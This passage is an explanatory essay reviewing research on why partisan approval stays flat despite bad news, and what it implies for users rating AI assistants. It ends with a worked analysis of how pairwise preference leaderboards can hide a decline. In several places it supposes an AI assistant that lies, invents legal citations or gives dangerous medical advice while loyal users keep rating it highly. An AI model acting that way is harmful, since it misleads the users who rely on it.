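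Republicans who saw the stories rated Trump's performance 4.5% lower than Republicans who saw few or none. The 4.5% comes from predicted ratings, which the researchers consider a better guide to the size of the effect than the 7.6% drop they report as a coefficient from their statistical model. Republicans opened only about 6% of the stories they saw, and those who opened more didn't react more strongly, so the headlines alone seem to have been enough. They didn't come to think worse of the media, as they might have if they had dismissed the stories as biased. Among Democrats, the predicted drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

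The experiment is good evidence that missing news keeps approval higher among some supporters, but it probably included few devoted ones. Fewer than 8% of its Republicans strongly approved of Trump at the start, compared with 71% in a national Pew poll that month. The experiment offered more answer choices, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap was much smaller for Democrats who strongly disapproved, at 60% in the experiment and 82% in the poll. The researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that such effects probably fade quickly and that Republicans' views of Trump may have hardened since 2017.

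### Critics who drop the party label

A composition effect could also keep a Republican president's approval among Republicans high. Pollsters count only people who currently call themselves Republicans in that rating, and those who turn against him may stop doing so.

Montagnes, Peskowitz and McCrain (2019), in *Bounding Partisan Approval Rates under Endogenous Partisanship*, estimated how large this effect could be. They used the last poll before the previous election as a baseline for the size of the president's party, then calculated his approval as if all the missing partisans approved and again as if none did. For example, if 30% of people called themselves Republicans before the election, 27% do now, and 85% of those approve of a Republican president, his approval in the original group could be anywhere from 76.5% to 86.5%.

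They applied this method to weekly Gallup polls covering Obama's presidency and Trump's first year. More partisans were missing in Trump's first year than at any point in Obama's eight. The lower estimate of Trump's approval among Republicans was under 80% in 40 of 49 weeks. That estimate is a worst case, since some of the missing Republicans surely still approved of him. The baseline may also have included a temporary surge in people calling themselves Republicans just before an election.

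Later evidence from Trump's first term counts against the idea that a shrinking party explained his steady rating. Pew Research Center (2020) found that the Republican share of registered voters dipped in 2017 but returned to its 2016 level. Morris (2019), in *Still no evidence of a decline in Republican party identification since 2016*, found a similar result in Gallup's polls. The share could have stayed steady while some people left the party and others joined. But Raymond (2018), in *Despite everything, Trump's support among Republicans is stable*, found that approval also held at around 90% among people who had voted for Trump, a group that includes them whichever party they now identify with.

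The Republican Party shrank more in Trump's second term. *Backlash to Trump has been more severe in his second term* (Morris) reports that the share of adults who were Republicans or leaned that way fell from 46% in 2024 to 40% by the end of 2025. The Democratic share also fell six points in Biden's first year. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* attributes the recent shifts against both parties to unpopular presidents, who drive away people with weak ties to a party. ABC News' *Fewer Americans calling themselves Republicans or Republican-leaning independents since 2015* (2026) reported that the Republican share fell again, to 39%, in early 2026.

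How much this affects a president's rating depends on whether a poll counts people who only lean toward his party. Gallup found that the share calling themselves Republicans outright fell by one point between 2024 and 2025. A poll by the research firm SSRS, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found a larger drop among registered voters, from 34% in 2024 to 28% in May 2026.

Comparing approval among a party's supporters over time can mislead if it ignores people who have left the party. AlterNet's *Stubborn GOP voters still back Trump despite his polling collapse* reports that the CNN analyst Harry Enten dismissed Trump's loss of Republican support as a "myth", because 84% of Republicans approved of him in 2026, compared with 85% at the same point in 2018. But the group had shrunk much more between the 2024 election and 2026 than between the 2016 election and 2018. If the 84% applied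 to Republicans and people who lean Republican together, and everyone who had left since 2024 disapproved of him, his approval in the 2024 group would have been about 73%.

YouGov's *Trump's net approval hits a new low* (2026) avoids the problem by looking at Trump's 2024 voters instead of current Republicans. In November 2026, a quarter of them didn't approve of his performance, compared with roughly a tenth of his 2016 voters in 2018. The true share could be higher, because people may not want to remember having supported something they now regret, as Offsetting Behaviour's *conditioning on partisanship* (2017) points out. So Trump has lost approval among people who once backed him, and the shrinking party hid some of the loss.

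### What a floor is evidence of

A floor in approval suggests that the remaining supporters haven't yet met news bad enough, or visible enough, to change their answer, but it doesn't prove that no such news exists. Nixon's approval among Republicans fell about 30 points after 1972, stayed at 53% or 54% from December 1973 to April 1974, and was down to 50% by July. The steady months could have passed for a floor on their own. Lebo and Cassino suspect that the number of Republicans was also shrinking, so those months probably hid further losses.

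Supporters may keep approving of a politician's performance without condoning what he did. In 1998, the year of the scandal over Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, an average of 86% of Democrats approved of his performance. Darr and colleagues cite research finding that Americans in both parties thought less of his morality and compassion even as his job approval rose.

Flat approval of an AI assistant would be just as ambiguous, and the remedy depends on the cause. If users haven't heard about the misbehavior, telling them should lower their ratings, as the headlines did among lukewarm Republicans. If the critics have left, a company could detect the drop in approval by surveying everyone who used the assistant before its behavior worsened. Neither step would help much with users who know what the assistant did and excuse it.

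## What do loyal supporters do with bad news about their own side?

In experiments, supporters who read something bad about their own candidate usually accept the unwelcome facts, at least in part, but their opinion of the candidate often doesn't change. Polls can't show how supporters react to such news. Experiments come closer because researchers choose what people read and then ask what they believe, whom they blame and how they feel about the candidate.

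Political scientists disagree about why. Some think supporters are defending a conclusion they want to keep, while others think many supporters are drawing reasonable conclusions from what they already believed. The two explanations differ on what it would take for approval to fall.

### How supporters argue with unwelcome information

According to the theory of motivated reasoning, people keep a running tally of how they feel about a candidate and update it with everything they learn about him. His name brings that feeling to mind before they have time to think. If news clashes with the feeling, they look for reasons to doubt the news, and the search reminds them of what they like about him.

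Suppose a voter who supports abortion rights learns that her favorite candidate opposes them. She might wonder whether the report is accurate, then remember his record on schools and his reputation for honesty. If those memories outweigh the news, she may like him more than before.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested parts of this process with 262 students, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action instead of news about politicians. Each student rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side. Taber and Lodge told them to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Students with strong views still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger.

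A computer timed the students' reading. On average, they spent one or two seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, but the difference was four to seven seconds among those who had strong views or knew a lot about politics. In one of the two experiments, students also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They wrote more thoughts about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were critical.

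In another task, the students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with the group that made it. Politically knowledgeable students chose groups they agreed with 70 to 75% of the time. Students who knew a lot or felt strongly generally held more extreme views after these tasks, even though they had seen, or could have seen, both sides. Those who knew little or had weak views showed much less bias.

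Taber and Lodge think knowledge makes the bias worse because it gives people material for counter-arguments. By the same logic, a devoted user who understands how AI models work may be better than a beginner at excusing a model's bad behavior.

### How much bad news it takes

Supporters eventually stop arguing against bad news if it keeps coming. In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for the amount of bad news after which a supporter stops defending a candidate and starts to rate him lower.

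The researchers recruited 207 people in eastern Iowa and got usable data from 189. Each person spent 25 minutes following a simulated presidential primary on a computer. They registered as Democrats or Republicans and then learned about four invented candidates from that party, so they couldn't choose by party. Headlines appeared and disappeared on the screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. Each headline named a topic, such as a candidate's position on Iraq, but not whether the news was good or bad, so participants couldn't use the headlines to avoid bad news.

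After about seven minutes, participants named their favorite and rated all four candidates from 0 to 100. The computer randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In one group, the candidates kept to their original ideologies. In the other four, each new piece of information had a 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% chance of being altered to clash with the participant's preferences. Participants rated the candidates twice more during the campaign and once after voting.

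Ratings of the original favorite rose slightly in the 0% and 10% groups, barely changed in the 20% group, and fell in the 40% and 80% groups.

In the 0%, 10% and 20% groups, people read more unwelcome information than these percentages suggest, because few voters agree with a candidate about everything. Even in the 0% group, an average of 15.5% of the information clashed with the reader's preferences. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to the share each person actually read. They used the random assignment to predict that share, so that people's own reading choices wouldn't distort the result. If *x* is the percentage of unwelcome information, the predicted change in the favorite's rating, compared with reading none, is:

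$$\Delta = 1.207x - 0.055x^2 + 0.0005x^3$$

The curve peaks when about 13% of the information is unwelcome, with a rating seven or eight points higher than when none is. The rating drops below that no-unwelcome-information level at about 28% (the rounded coefficients shown here give 30%). A voter on this curve could disagree with a quarter of what she learned about her favorite and still like him more than if she had agreed with all of it.

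The evidence for the initial rise is weak. Guess and Coppock (2018) point out in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that small amounts of bad news had effects too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment. The peak also lies below the average amount of bad news in every assigned group, so its location depends heavily on the type of curve the researchers chose. The later fall is better established, because ratings changed significantly more in the 40% and 80% groups than in the other three.

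Other measurements fit the idea that people were defending their favorite. Participants took about 10% longer to read unwelcome information about him. Those who saw a small amount of it later recalled more good things about him than any other group, perhaps because they had been reminding themselves of his merits.

Redlawsk and colleagues suspected that anxiety eventually ends this defense by making people pay closer attention. Before and after the campaign, participants rated how well ten words, such as "distressed", "nervous" and "hostile", described their feelings. Negative feelings didn't change among people who saw the least unwelcome information. They increased more in groups that saw more of it, except that the increase was smaller in the group that saw the most. That group also found the vote easier and felt more confident about it. Fewer than 20% of them voted for their original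 favorite, so most had apparently given up on him and stopped worrying. The researchers couldn't establish that anxiety caused candidate ratings to fall, because they measured anxiety only before and after the campaign.

The 13% and 28% figures don't apply to real politicians, let alone AI assistants. Participants had known the candidates for only seven minutes before the bad news began, and much of that news was policy disagreement, which is very different from deception or harm. Redlawsk and colleagues expect that long-standing supporters would need far more bad news to change their minds.

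### Accepting the fact without lowering the rating

A supporter who wants to keep approving can deny that the bad thing happened, admit it happened without changing her rating, or admit it and blame someone else. All three leave approval flat, but better evidence would counter only the denial.

Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, tested denial during the 2016 presidential campaign. Donald Trump had described crime as rising in his convention speech, although FBI figures showed a long decline. In September, the researchers gave about 4,200 people, in two samples, either an unrelated article or one of several versions of a news story about the speech. Some versions included the FBI figures. Others also included a response from Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, who disputed the figures and, in one version, also suggested that the FBI was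 politically biased.

Participants then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a greater increase. In one sample, Trump supporters who read his claim without a correction averaged 4.17, while those who also read the FBI figures averaged 3.31. Those who read the claim, the figures and Manafort's attack on the FBI averaged 3.65, so the attack did not cancel the correction.

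Trump supporters partly resisted the correction. They rated the story as less fair when it included the FBI figures, and in one sample they trusted federal crime statistics less. They still revised their beliefs about crime, but their opinion of Trump did not measurably change.

A second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, had a similar result. Trump had said that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half the participants read a correction saying that unemployment had fallen in both states, and Trump supporters who saw it became less likely to think unemployment had risen. Five days later, they were also less likely to say that Trump had won the debate. But the correction had no clear effect on how much they liked him or whether they planned to vote for him. A loyal user might likewise judge a bad reply from an assistant harshly without changing their overall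 opinion of the assistant.

The corrections may still have lowered approval. In the larger sample of the crime experiment, Trump's favorability among his supporters was 0.21 points lower on a five-point scale when they saw the FBI figures. That difference was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a drop of more than 0.4 points.

Nyhan and colleagues tested only one false claim at a time, and note that a series of corrections might have hurt Trump more. They also note that he was already notorious for exaggerating. Supporters who backed him despite knowing this would have learned about crime from the correction without learning much about him.

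### Accepting the fact and blaming someone else

Supporters can agree that things are bad without thinking less of their candidate if they blame someone else. In four experiments, Bisgaard (2019, *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*) gave people in the United States and Denmark either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they disagreed about who was responsible. They credited their own party for good news and blamed others for bad news.

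Bisgaard also gave participants credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible, but this did little to reduce the difference. People found the same argument more or less persuasive depending on whether the economic news was good or bad. They also made such arguments unprompted when he asked open-ended questions that didn't mention the president or government. Explaining why a favorite is responsible may therefore do little to persuade supporters, because they judge the explanation by its conclusion.

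Survey experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic produced the same pattern. Good or bad news changed Democrats' and Republicans' assessments of the country's performance by similar amounts. But Republicans held Trump more responsible after good news than after bad news, while Democrats did the opposite. When Joe Biden was president, Democrats held him more responsible after good news, and Republicans held him more responsible after bad news.

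An excuse can keep approval flat as conduct worsens only if it still works for more serious failures. *Policy Blame Game* offers some evidence that selective blame does. It surveyed people about pandemic rules on masks and businesses in places where the mayor and the governor could come from different parties. The more someone opposed a policy, the more likely they were to blame the leader from the other party. But opposition to the policy wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the strongest opponents could explain the pattern. The comparison also requires another leader to blame.

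### Answers that supporters don't believe

Some of what looks like denial may be expressive responding, in which people answer a survey to show support for their side instead of reporting what they believe. A Trump supporter might know that crime has risen under Trump but say it has fallen because the question sounds like an invitation to criticize him.

Researchers can test whether people are only cheering for their side by paying for correct answers. If they are, a small reward should persuade some of them to say what they really think. Guess and Coppock cite research by Bullock, Prior and others, who attribute at least part of partisans' apparent ignorance of the facts to this cheering, known as expressive responding. On this view, supporters often know the bad news already, and denial is less common than surveys suggest.

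Paying people for correct answers may not reveal their sincere beliefs either. Nyhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Khanna and Sood in which people who were paid gave more correct answers but also thought the study was less fair. Some may have given the answer they expected the researchers to reward while privately disagreeing with it.

This method can't correct approval ratings, because "Do you approve?" has no right answer to pay for. If a user gives an assistant five stars to annoy its critics, a company would have to look elsewhere for signs that she trusts the assistant less, such as whether she has started checking its work.

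### The case against motivated reasoning

Guess and Coppock question whether bad news often strengthens support. In three experiments, they randomly assigned people to see evidence for or against a policy and compared how supporters and opponents reacted. Shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people saw evidence about gun control. Another 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage, and 683 read research summaries about the death penalty.

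The researchers made 24 estimates of how a particular kind of evidence affected supporters or opponents. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. In the death penalty experiment, for instance, both sides' belief that executions deter crime was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after two favorable studies than after two unfavorable ones.

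These averages could hide a few people who reacted the other way, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. The gun control evidence also had little effect on people's views, perhaps because they had just been through an intense national debate. Even when people moved in the direction of the evidence, they didn't necessarily move far. Opponents of the death penalty changed their minds about deterrence much more than about the death penalty itself, just as Trump's supporters changed their minds about crime more than about him.

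A deeper objection is that people can resist bad news without wanting to protect their side. Kim explains this argument in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have also made it. A cancer specialist who dismisses a news story about a herbal cure may be relying on her knowledge of cancer, even though she would be delighted if the cure worked. Values can have a similar effect. One argument against gun control in Taber and Lodge's study was that handgun accidents killed fewer than 15 children under six. Someone who cares more about those children than about gun rights could find this unconvincing for reasons unrelated to party loyalty.

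Most experiments can't separate these explanations, because researchers randomly assign the information but not the desire to reach a particular conclusion. People who start with different opinions usually also differ in knowledge and values.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how an unbiased person could look stubborn. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds that a belief is true by a number reflecting the strength of the evidence:

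$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

Suppose a longtime user is 99% sure that an assistant is honest, while a new user is only 50% sure. Both read independent reports that it lied, and both think each report is four times as likely if the assistant is dishonest as if it is honest. Each report therefore divides both users' odds that the assistant is honest by four.

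| Reports of lying | Longtime user's belief that it is honest | New user's belief that it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 96% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 6% |
| 3 | 61% | 2% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.4% |

The longtime user gives every report the same weight as the new user does, even though she barely reacts to the first one and then loses confidence quickly, as if she had reached a tipping point. If her trust came from years of good experience, her weak first reaction is reasonable.

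In this example, however, bad news can never make her trust the assistant more, which is why the initial rise in the tipping-point experiment matters so much. A reliable rise would be hard to explain as ordinary caution, but the rise is the least certain part of the result. Even a reliable rise wouldn't settle the question. Guess and Coppock note that Bayesian reasoning can produce one if people disagree about what the evidence means. For example, a voter who thinks a newspaper attacks only honest politicians could take its attack on her favorite as a good sign.

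Selective blame may be reasonable too. Someone who believes that a president usually manages things well has grounds to suspect another cause when things go badly. In the pandemic experiments, beliefs about the president's competence predicted how people assigned responsibility, and party identity added little. During Biden's presidency, participants who were asked to be even-handed and told that they would have to justify their answers assigned responsibility just as selectively as the other participants. These results support sincere belief over motivated reasoning as the explanation, although motivated reasoning may have shaped people's beliefs about competence in the first place.

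The size of partisan bias is also in dispute. *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability* (Ang, Reeves and colleagues, 2022), the study WashU described, found that economic opinion changed only modestly after Trump's 2016 victory. It concluded that partisanship doesn't seriously undermine presidential accountability. Bisgaard's results are a reason for caution about that conclusion, since people can agree that the economy is bad and still disagree about whether to blame the president.

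Motivated reasoning seems to occur under some conditions. Kim provoked hostility toward the other party in randomly chosen participants, which made them less receptive to unwelcome evidence. Taber and Lodge accept that skepticism can be rational when a belief rests on careful thought and the new information comes from a political opponent. They object to distorting evidence so much that it always supports what one already believes.

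### Severe, repeated and undeniable misbehavior

None of these experiments confronted supporters with repeated, proven and serious misconduct, so predictions about it have to come from the theories.

If misbehavior is repeated, both motivated reasoning with a tipping point and strong initial trust predict that approval will stay high for a while and then fall faster. They differ mainly at the start, when approval can rise under motivated reasoning. The timing of incidents may also matter. In the simulated primary, all the bad news arrived within about 18 minutes. If supporters stop defending their side because they become anxious, the same amount of bad news spread over a year might never make them anxious enough at any one time. A Bayesian with a good memory would reach the same conclusion in both cases.

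If supporters reason as Bayesians, their approval after severe misbehavior should depend on what the incident reveals about the assistant as well as on how much harm it did. A small lie to cover up a mistake could be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a disastrous mistake that any assistant could make. If supporters engage in motivated reasoning, the effect is unclear, because a more serious incident threatens their opinion of the assistant more but also gives them a stronger reason to defend that opinion. Supporters who accept the facts but care more about the assistant's other qualities should lower their ratings once the harm outweighs those qualities.

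Undeniable proof of bad behavior should lower approval among people who doubted the facts, including those who trusted the assistant for good reason, but have much less effect on people who already accept the facts. If they give high ratings to show support for their side, they may keep doing so while privately trusting the assistant less. If they blame someone else, proof that the incident happened doesn't refute their excuse, and they may keep using it after repeated incidents as long as there is someone plausible to blame. An assistant's users can blame the company that made it, just as a politician's supporters can blame the other party.

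## How does "the other side is worse" keep approval from falling?

Comparison with a disliked rival can keep support for a politician steady in two ways. A voter may condemn what her candidate did but vote for him anyway because she thinks his opponent would be worse. Or her hostility toward the other side may make her dismiss bad news about her own. If a pollster asks only about the conduct, only the first kind of voter will condemn it.

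AI assistants have rivals too, and companies often judge them by asking people to choose between two replies. These comparisons can miss a decline even when people feel no loyalty to one assistant or hostility toward another, because they measure only which reply people prefer. If both assistants get worse by the same amount, the results can stay the same.

### Voting against the other party

Negative partisanship is support for one side that rests mainly on dislike of the other. *The rise of negative partisanship and the nationalization of U.S. elections* (Abramowitz and Webster, 2016) uses it to explain why straight-ticket voting rose while fewer voters identified with a party. In 2012, only 63% of American voters called themselves Democrats or Republicans when first asked, the lowest share the survey had recorded. Yet 81% of party supporters, including those who only leaned toward a party,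 voted for the same party for president, House and Senate, compared with between 55% and 63% from 1972 to 1988.

In the same surveys, people rated each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Between 1980 and 2012, supporters' average rating of their own party barely moved, from 72 to 70, while their rating of the other party fell from 45 to 30. Dislike of the other party also predicted loyal voting better than fondness for one's own. Other things being equal, rating the other party 10 degrees lower went with about 55% higher odds of voting loyally in the 2008 and 2012 elections, compared with about 30% higher odds for rating one's own party 10 degrees higher.

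In a two-party system, a voter who can't stand one party has only the other to vote for, even if she thinks poorly of it or hears bad news about it. The surveys can't establish that dislike causes loyal voting, though, because strong political views could produce both.

Researchers disagree about how much of partisanship is negative. *Negative Partisanship* (2018) describes Americans as largely aligning against one party instead of affiliating with the other. In *Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship*, Lee, Lelkes and colleagues (2022) used several national surveys and two experiments and found that most Americans' partisanship is at least as positive as it is negative. They also tested people's willingness to make the other side lose money separately from their willingness to give money to their own, as Sanders describes in an article for the Annenberg School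 for Communication. Good Authority reports that the share of Americans calling themselves "strong" Democrats or Republicans rose from 24% in 1976 to 44% in 2020, which would be odd if they felt only dislike for the other party.

Both views could be right. People may support a party mainly because they feel attached to it, while growing dislike of the other side may explain why they abandon their own party less often than they used to.

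The most committed partisans are not reliably the most hostile. In *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, Bankert and Zingher (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans in August 2024. Partisans rated the other party's supporters about 24 out of 100 on average, but strength of partisanship correlated only 0.11 to 0.15 with three measures of hostility, explaining no more than about 2% of the variation in any of them. Careless answers may have weakened some of the results, but when they used a more detailed measure of party identity and looked only at people who spent more time on the survey, the correlation with coldness toward the other side was still only 0.17. By analogy, someone devoted to one AI assistant may have no strong feelings about its rivals.

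### Condemning the conduct and keeping the candidate

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how many voters would desert a candidate of their own party over undemocratic conduct. In 2018, they had 1,691 Americans choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly assigned each candidate a party, policies and a personal background. In some contests, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The respondents understood that these positions were undemocratic, since the vast majority had rated such practices that way one to three weeks earlier.

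When the candidates came from different parties and neither took an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their party's candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8% still chose that candidate, a drop of 8.3 points, or about 13% of the original support.

People were less willing to desert an undemocratic candidate when doing so meant giving up more on policy. If the two candidates had the same policies, or policy differences that canceled out, 15.9% of respondents deserted the undemocratic one. That share dropped substantially as the candidates' policies moved apart. Graham and Svolik also estimated that the undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points among voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies, but only 3.0 points among those who strongly preferred one set of policies, although the second estimate is very imprecise.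 We would expect this pattern if voters dislike the conduct but weigh it against what they would give up.

Fear of the other side winning can't be the whole explanation, because respondents also judged their own side more leniently. Strong supporters of an undemocratic candidate's party were less than half as likely to punish the candidate as people who leaned toward the opposing party. The leniency persisted in contests between two candidates from the same party, where the other side couldn't win.

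When someone votes for a candidate who behaved badly, we can't tell from the vote whether they excused the conduct or condemned it and voted for the candidate anyway. Aarslew (2022), in *Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?*, separated these two reactions with experiments on 2,500 people in Denmark and 2,500 in Mexico. Some participants read that a particular party had bought votes, pressured voters or stuffed ballot boxes, while others read a harmless account of televised debates. They then rated how fair the election was, how much they supported the government and how legitimate they considered it.

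Supporters of the cheating party lowered their rating of it as much as everyone else did. But the strongest partisans still preferred a government of their own party that had cheated to one of the other party that hadn't. They thought so little of the other party that their opinion of their own could drop a lot and still be higher.

Aarslew found no double standard where Graham and Svolik had found one. The type of misconduct may explain the difference. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for stuffing a ballot box, the kind of misconduct Aarslew studied. Graham and Svolik studied gerrymandering and similar practices, which they deliberately described in neutral terms, and they acknowledge that a partisan could see some of these as correcting an existing unfairness. If so, people excuse misconduct when they can find a justification for it, and otherwise accept that it is wrong but decide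 that other considerations matter more.

Surveys probably exaggerate how much voters punish misconduct. Incerti combined many experiments that told voters about corrupt politicians. The politicians lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments and none in field experiments, where people cast real votes. He suspects that survey respondents give the respectable answer because a hypothetical vote has no consequences for them, and that some field experiments failed to inform voters.

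Graham and Svolik also studied one real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House. The day before the election, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast in person on election day. Voters punished the candidate only in politically moderate precincts. In heavily partisan ones, the assault made no evident difference.

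### Hostility and the reading of evidence

Voters who decide that something else matters more than misconduct still know about it. Kim ran two experiments, with 6,020 people in total, to test whether hostility toward the other party makes people less willing to take in evidence at all.

In the first experiment, 1,514 people read a message about whether the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, was raising or lowering medical costs. A comparison group read something unrelated, and nobody tried to provoke the participants. Both Democrats and Republicans moved toward the evidence they saw, even when it was unwelcome to their party. Weak evidence moved them less than strong evidence, but it didn't make them more biased. Their overall rating of Obama didn't change, much as Trump's supporters had accepted the crime figures without changing their opinion of him. When Kim surveyed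 participants again 80 and 160 days later, most of the effects had faded, and the effects of unwelcome evidence had faded no faster than those of welcome evidence.

The second experiment, with 4,506 people, added hostility. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and what they disliked about the other party. The messages also came in civil and insulting versions. One insulting version called Republicans in Washington "idiotic" but made the same factual case as the civil one.

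The table shows how far the evidence moved people's opinion of the law, on a scale of 0 to 100. The calm setting combined self-critical writing with a civil message. The hostile settings had the hostile writing task, the insults, or both.

| Evidence | Calm setting | Hostile settings |
|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome to the reader's party | 6 points | 3 points |
| Welcome to the reader's party | 4 points | 7 points |

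Reading the same evidence pushed Democrats and Republicans about five points further apart on average in the hostile settings but, if anything, slightly closer together in the calm one.

Kim randomly assigned people to calm or hostile settings, which makes these results stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than most earlier experiments could provide. He also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would have revised their opinions. People in the calm setting came close to the simulation, but people in the hostile settings differed from it markedly.

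Some of the gap may arise because readers sensibly distrust a writer who resorts to insults. But that doesn't explain the results for people who read civil messages after the hostile writing task. Among Republicans in that group, favorable evidence about the law had no effect, though it had moved Republicans in the calm setting by 6 points.

The experiment measured opinions of a health law, not of a politician caught misbehaving, and only in the minutes after people read the message. Other research also makes it harder to blame hostility in general. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood ran five experiments with 12,341 people in which they reversed the equivalent of three decades of growing hostility between the parties. They measured outcomes such as how participants reacted to information about their own members of Congress, and found no evidence of an effect on many of these outcomes. Kim's writing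 task had changed people's feelings about the parties by only about half as much. The University of Bergen describes an experiment in several countries in which reducing polarization strengthened support for democratic principles, except in the United States, where it had no effect.

Perhaps Kim's writing task worked more by reminding people of the conflict between the parties just before they read the evidence than by increasing their dislike of the other party. If that is right, the setting in which people hear bad news matters more than their long-standing feelings. A devoted user of an AI assistant might accept a sober report that it gives dangerous medical advice but dismiss the same facts in a post that mocks its fans.

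### Replies that point to the other side's faults

A politician facing a scandal can create the hostile setting himself by attacking his opponents. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this with real scandals in which four American politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. After reading or watching a report, some participants were told that the politician had not responded. Others saw an invented reply in which he falsely called the report fake. One version of the reply rallied his supporters against his opponents, and another emphasized how hard it is to know what to believe.

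In two experiments that used both text and video, the reply attacking opponents modestly raised support for the politician after a written report, by 0.15 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw the written report and no reply said they wouldn't support him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either reply calling the report fake news.

However, a false denial may be enough to raise support without an attack on opponents. After written reports, the reply that only sowed doubt did about as well as the attack, raising support by 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations. The attack had a clearer advantage against video, but it worked in only one of the two experiments, where it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Sowing doubt didn't work against video in either. The experiment in which the attack worked took place just after the 2022 midterm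 elections, when partisan feeling may have been strong.

Whataboutism, or answering an accusation with "you do it too", can deflect criticism without denying it by challenging the accuser's right to criticize. In survey experiments on foreign policy, Americans became less supportive of their government's criticism of another country when that country replied that the United States had done the same. The reply reduced support most when the American misdeeds were recent and similar, and it was about as effective from Russia as from Germany. Those participants belonged to the accusing side, so accepting the reply meant admitting a fault of their own. A loyal supporter of the accused can accept it more easily because it is what she would like to hear.

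An AI user can deflect criticism in the same way. When told that his assistant invents legal citations, he might answer that its main rival invents more. If he is right, he has a good reason not to switch, but he still can't trust the citations.

### Why rankings miss a decline that rivals share

No page of user complaints is needed to see how comparison can hide bad behavior in AI models. The standard formula for preference pairs, which turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning, is enough. Let *r* now stand for how good raters find a whole model, and suppose that two rival models both get worse by the same amount, *d*. The chance that model A beats model B is then:

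$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big((r_A - d) - (r_B - d)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

An equal decline in both models cancels out, however large it is. Suppose A starts with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, so A wins 73% of the time. Both companies then cut corners, and raters find each model three units worse. The scores are now −1 and −2, and A still wins 73% of the time. If every model on a leaderboard declines equally, the win rates and the ranking stay the same.

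Graham and Svolik's model of voting has the same structure. Each candidate has a score that falls as his policies get further from the voter's own, and drops by a fixed amount if he takes an undemocratic position. The logistic function converts the difference between the two scores into the chance of a vote. If both candidates take equally undemocratic positions, the penalties cancel and the vote splits as it would if neither had, even if voters are disgusted with both.

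The declines cancel out only if A and B worsen equally. If A worsens more than B, A's win rate falls. The decline would also show up if the company compared the new A with a saved old version, because the new one, three units worse, would win only about 5% of those contests.

Even comparisons with an earlier version can mislead if a company compares each version only with the one before it. If each update makes a model worse by a tenth of a unit, the new version wins 47.5% of contests against its predecessor, which the company could easily mistake for a tie. After 20 such updates, the model is two units worse than the original and would beat it only 12% of the time, but nobody has compared the two.

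### What a loyalty bonus does to a comparison

Now suppose that raters can see which model wrote each reply, and that they are loyal to A. The simplest way to represent their loyalty is a fixed bonus of 1 on A's score:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A + 1 - r_B)$$

If the two models are equally good, A wins 73% of the time instead of 50%. A's win rate drops to 50% only when A is one unit worse than B. The table shows what happens as A gets worse and B stays the same.

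| How much worse A is than B | A's win rate without loyalty | A's win rate with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |

With a bonus of this size, A's win rate still falls at every step. A company that tracked changes in the win rate would notice the decline, but one that only checked whether A was still ahead would not notice until A was a full unit worse.

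Stronger loyalty nearly hides the deterioration. With a bonus of 4, A wins 98% of contests when the two models are equally good and 95% after it becomes one unit worse. Without a bonus, the same deterioration would cut its win rate from 50% to 27%. With the large bonus, A's win rate stays nearly flat at first, then drops steeply once the deterioration offsets most of the bonus. On a chart, this would look like a floor that eventually gave way, or like the tipping point in the simulated primary, even though every rater in the example judges the model's behavior accurately.

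Hostility would add to the delay if it distorted how raters judged the evidence. In Kim's experiment, unwelcome evidence had half as much effect in the hostile settings. If loyal raters likewise registered only half of A's deterioration, a bonus of 1 would keep A from falling behind B until A was two units worse. The halving comes from opinions about a health law, so it is only an illustration here.

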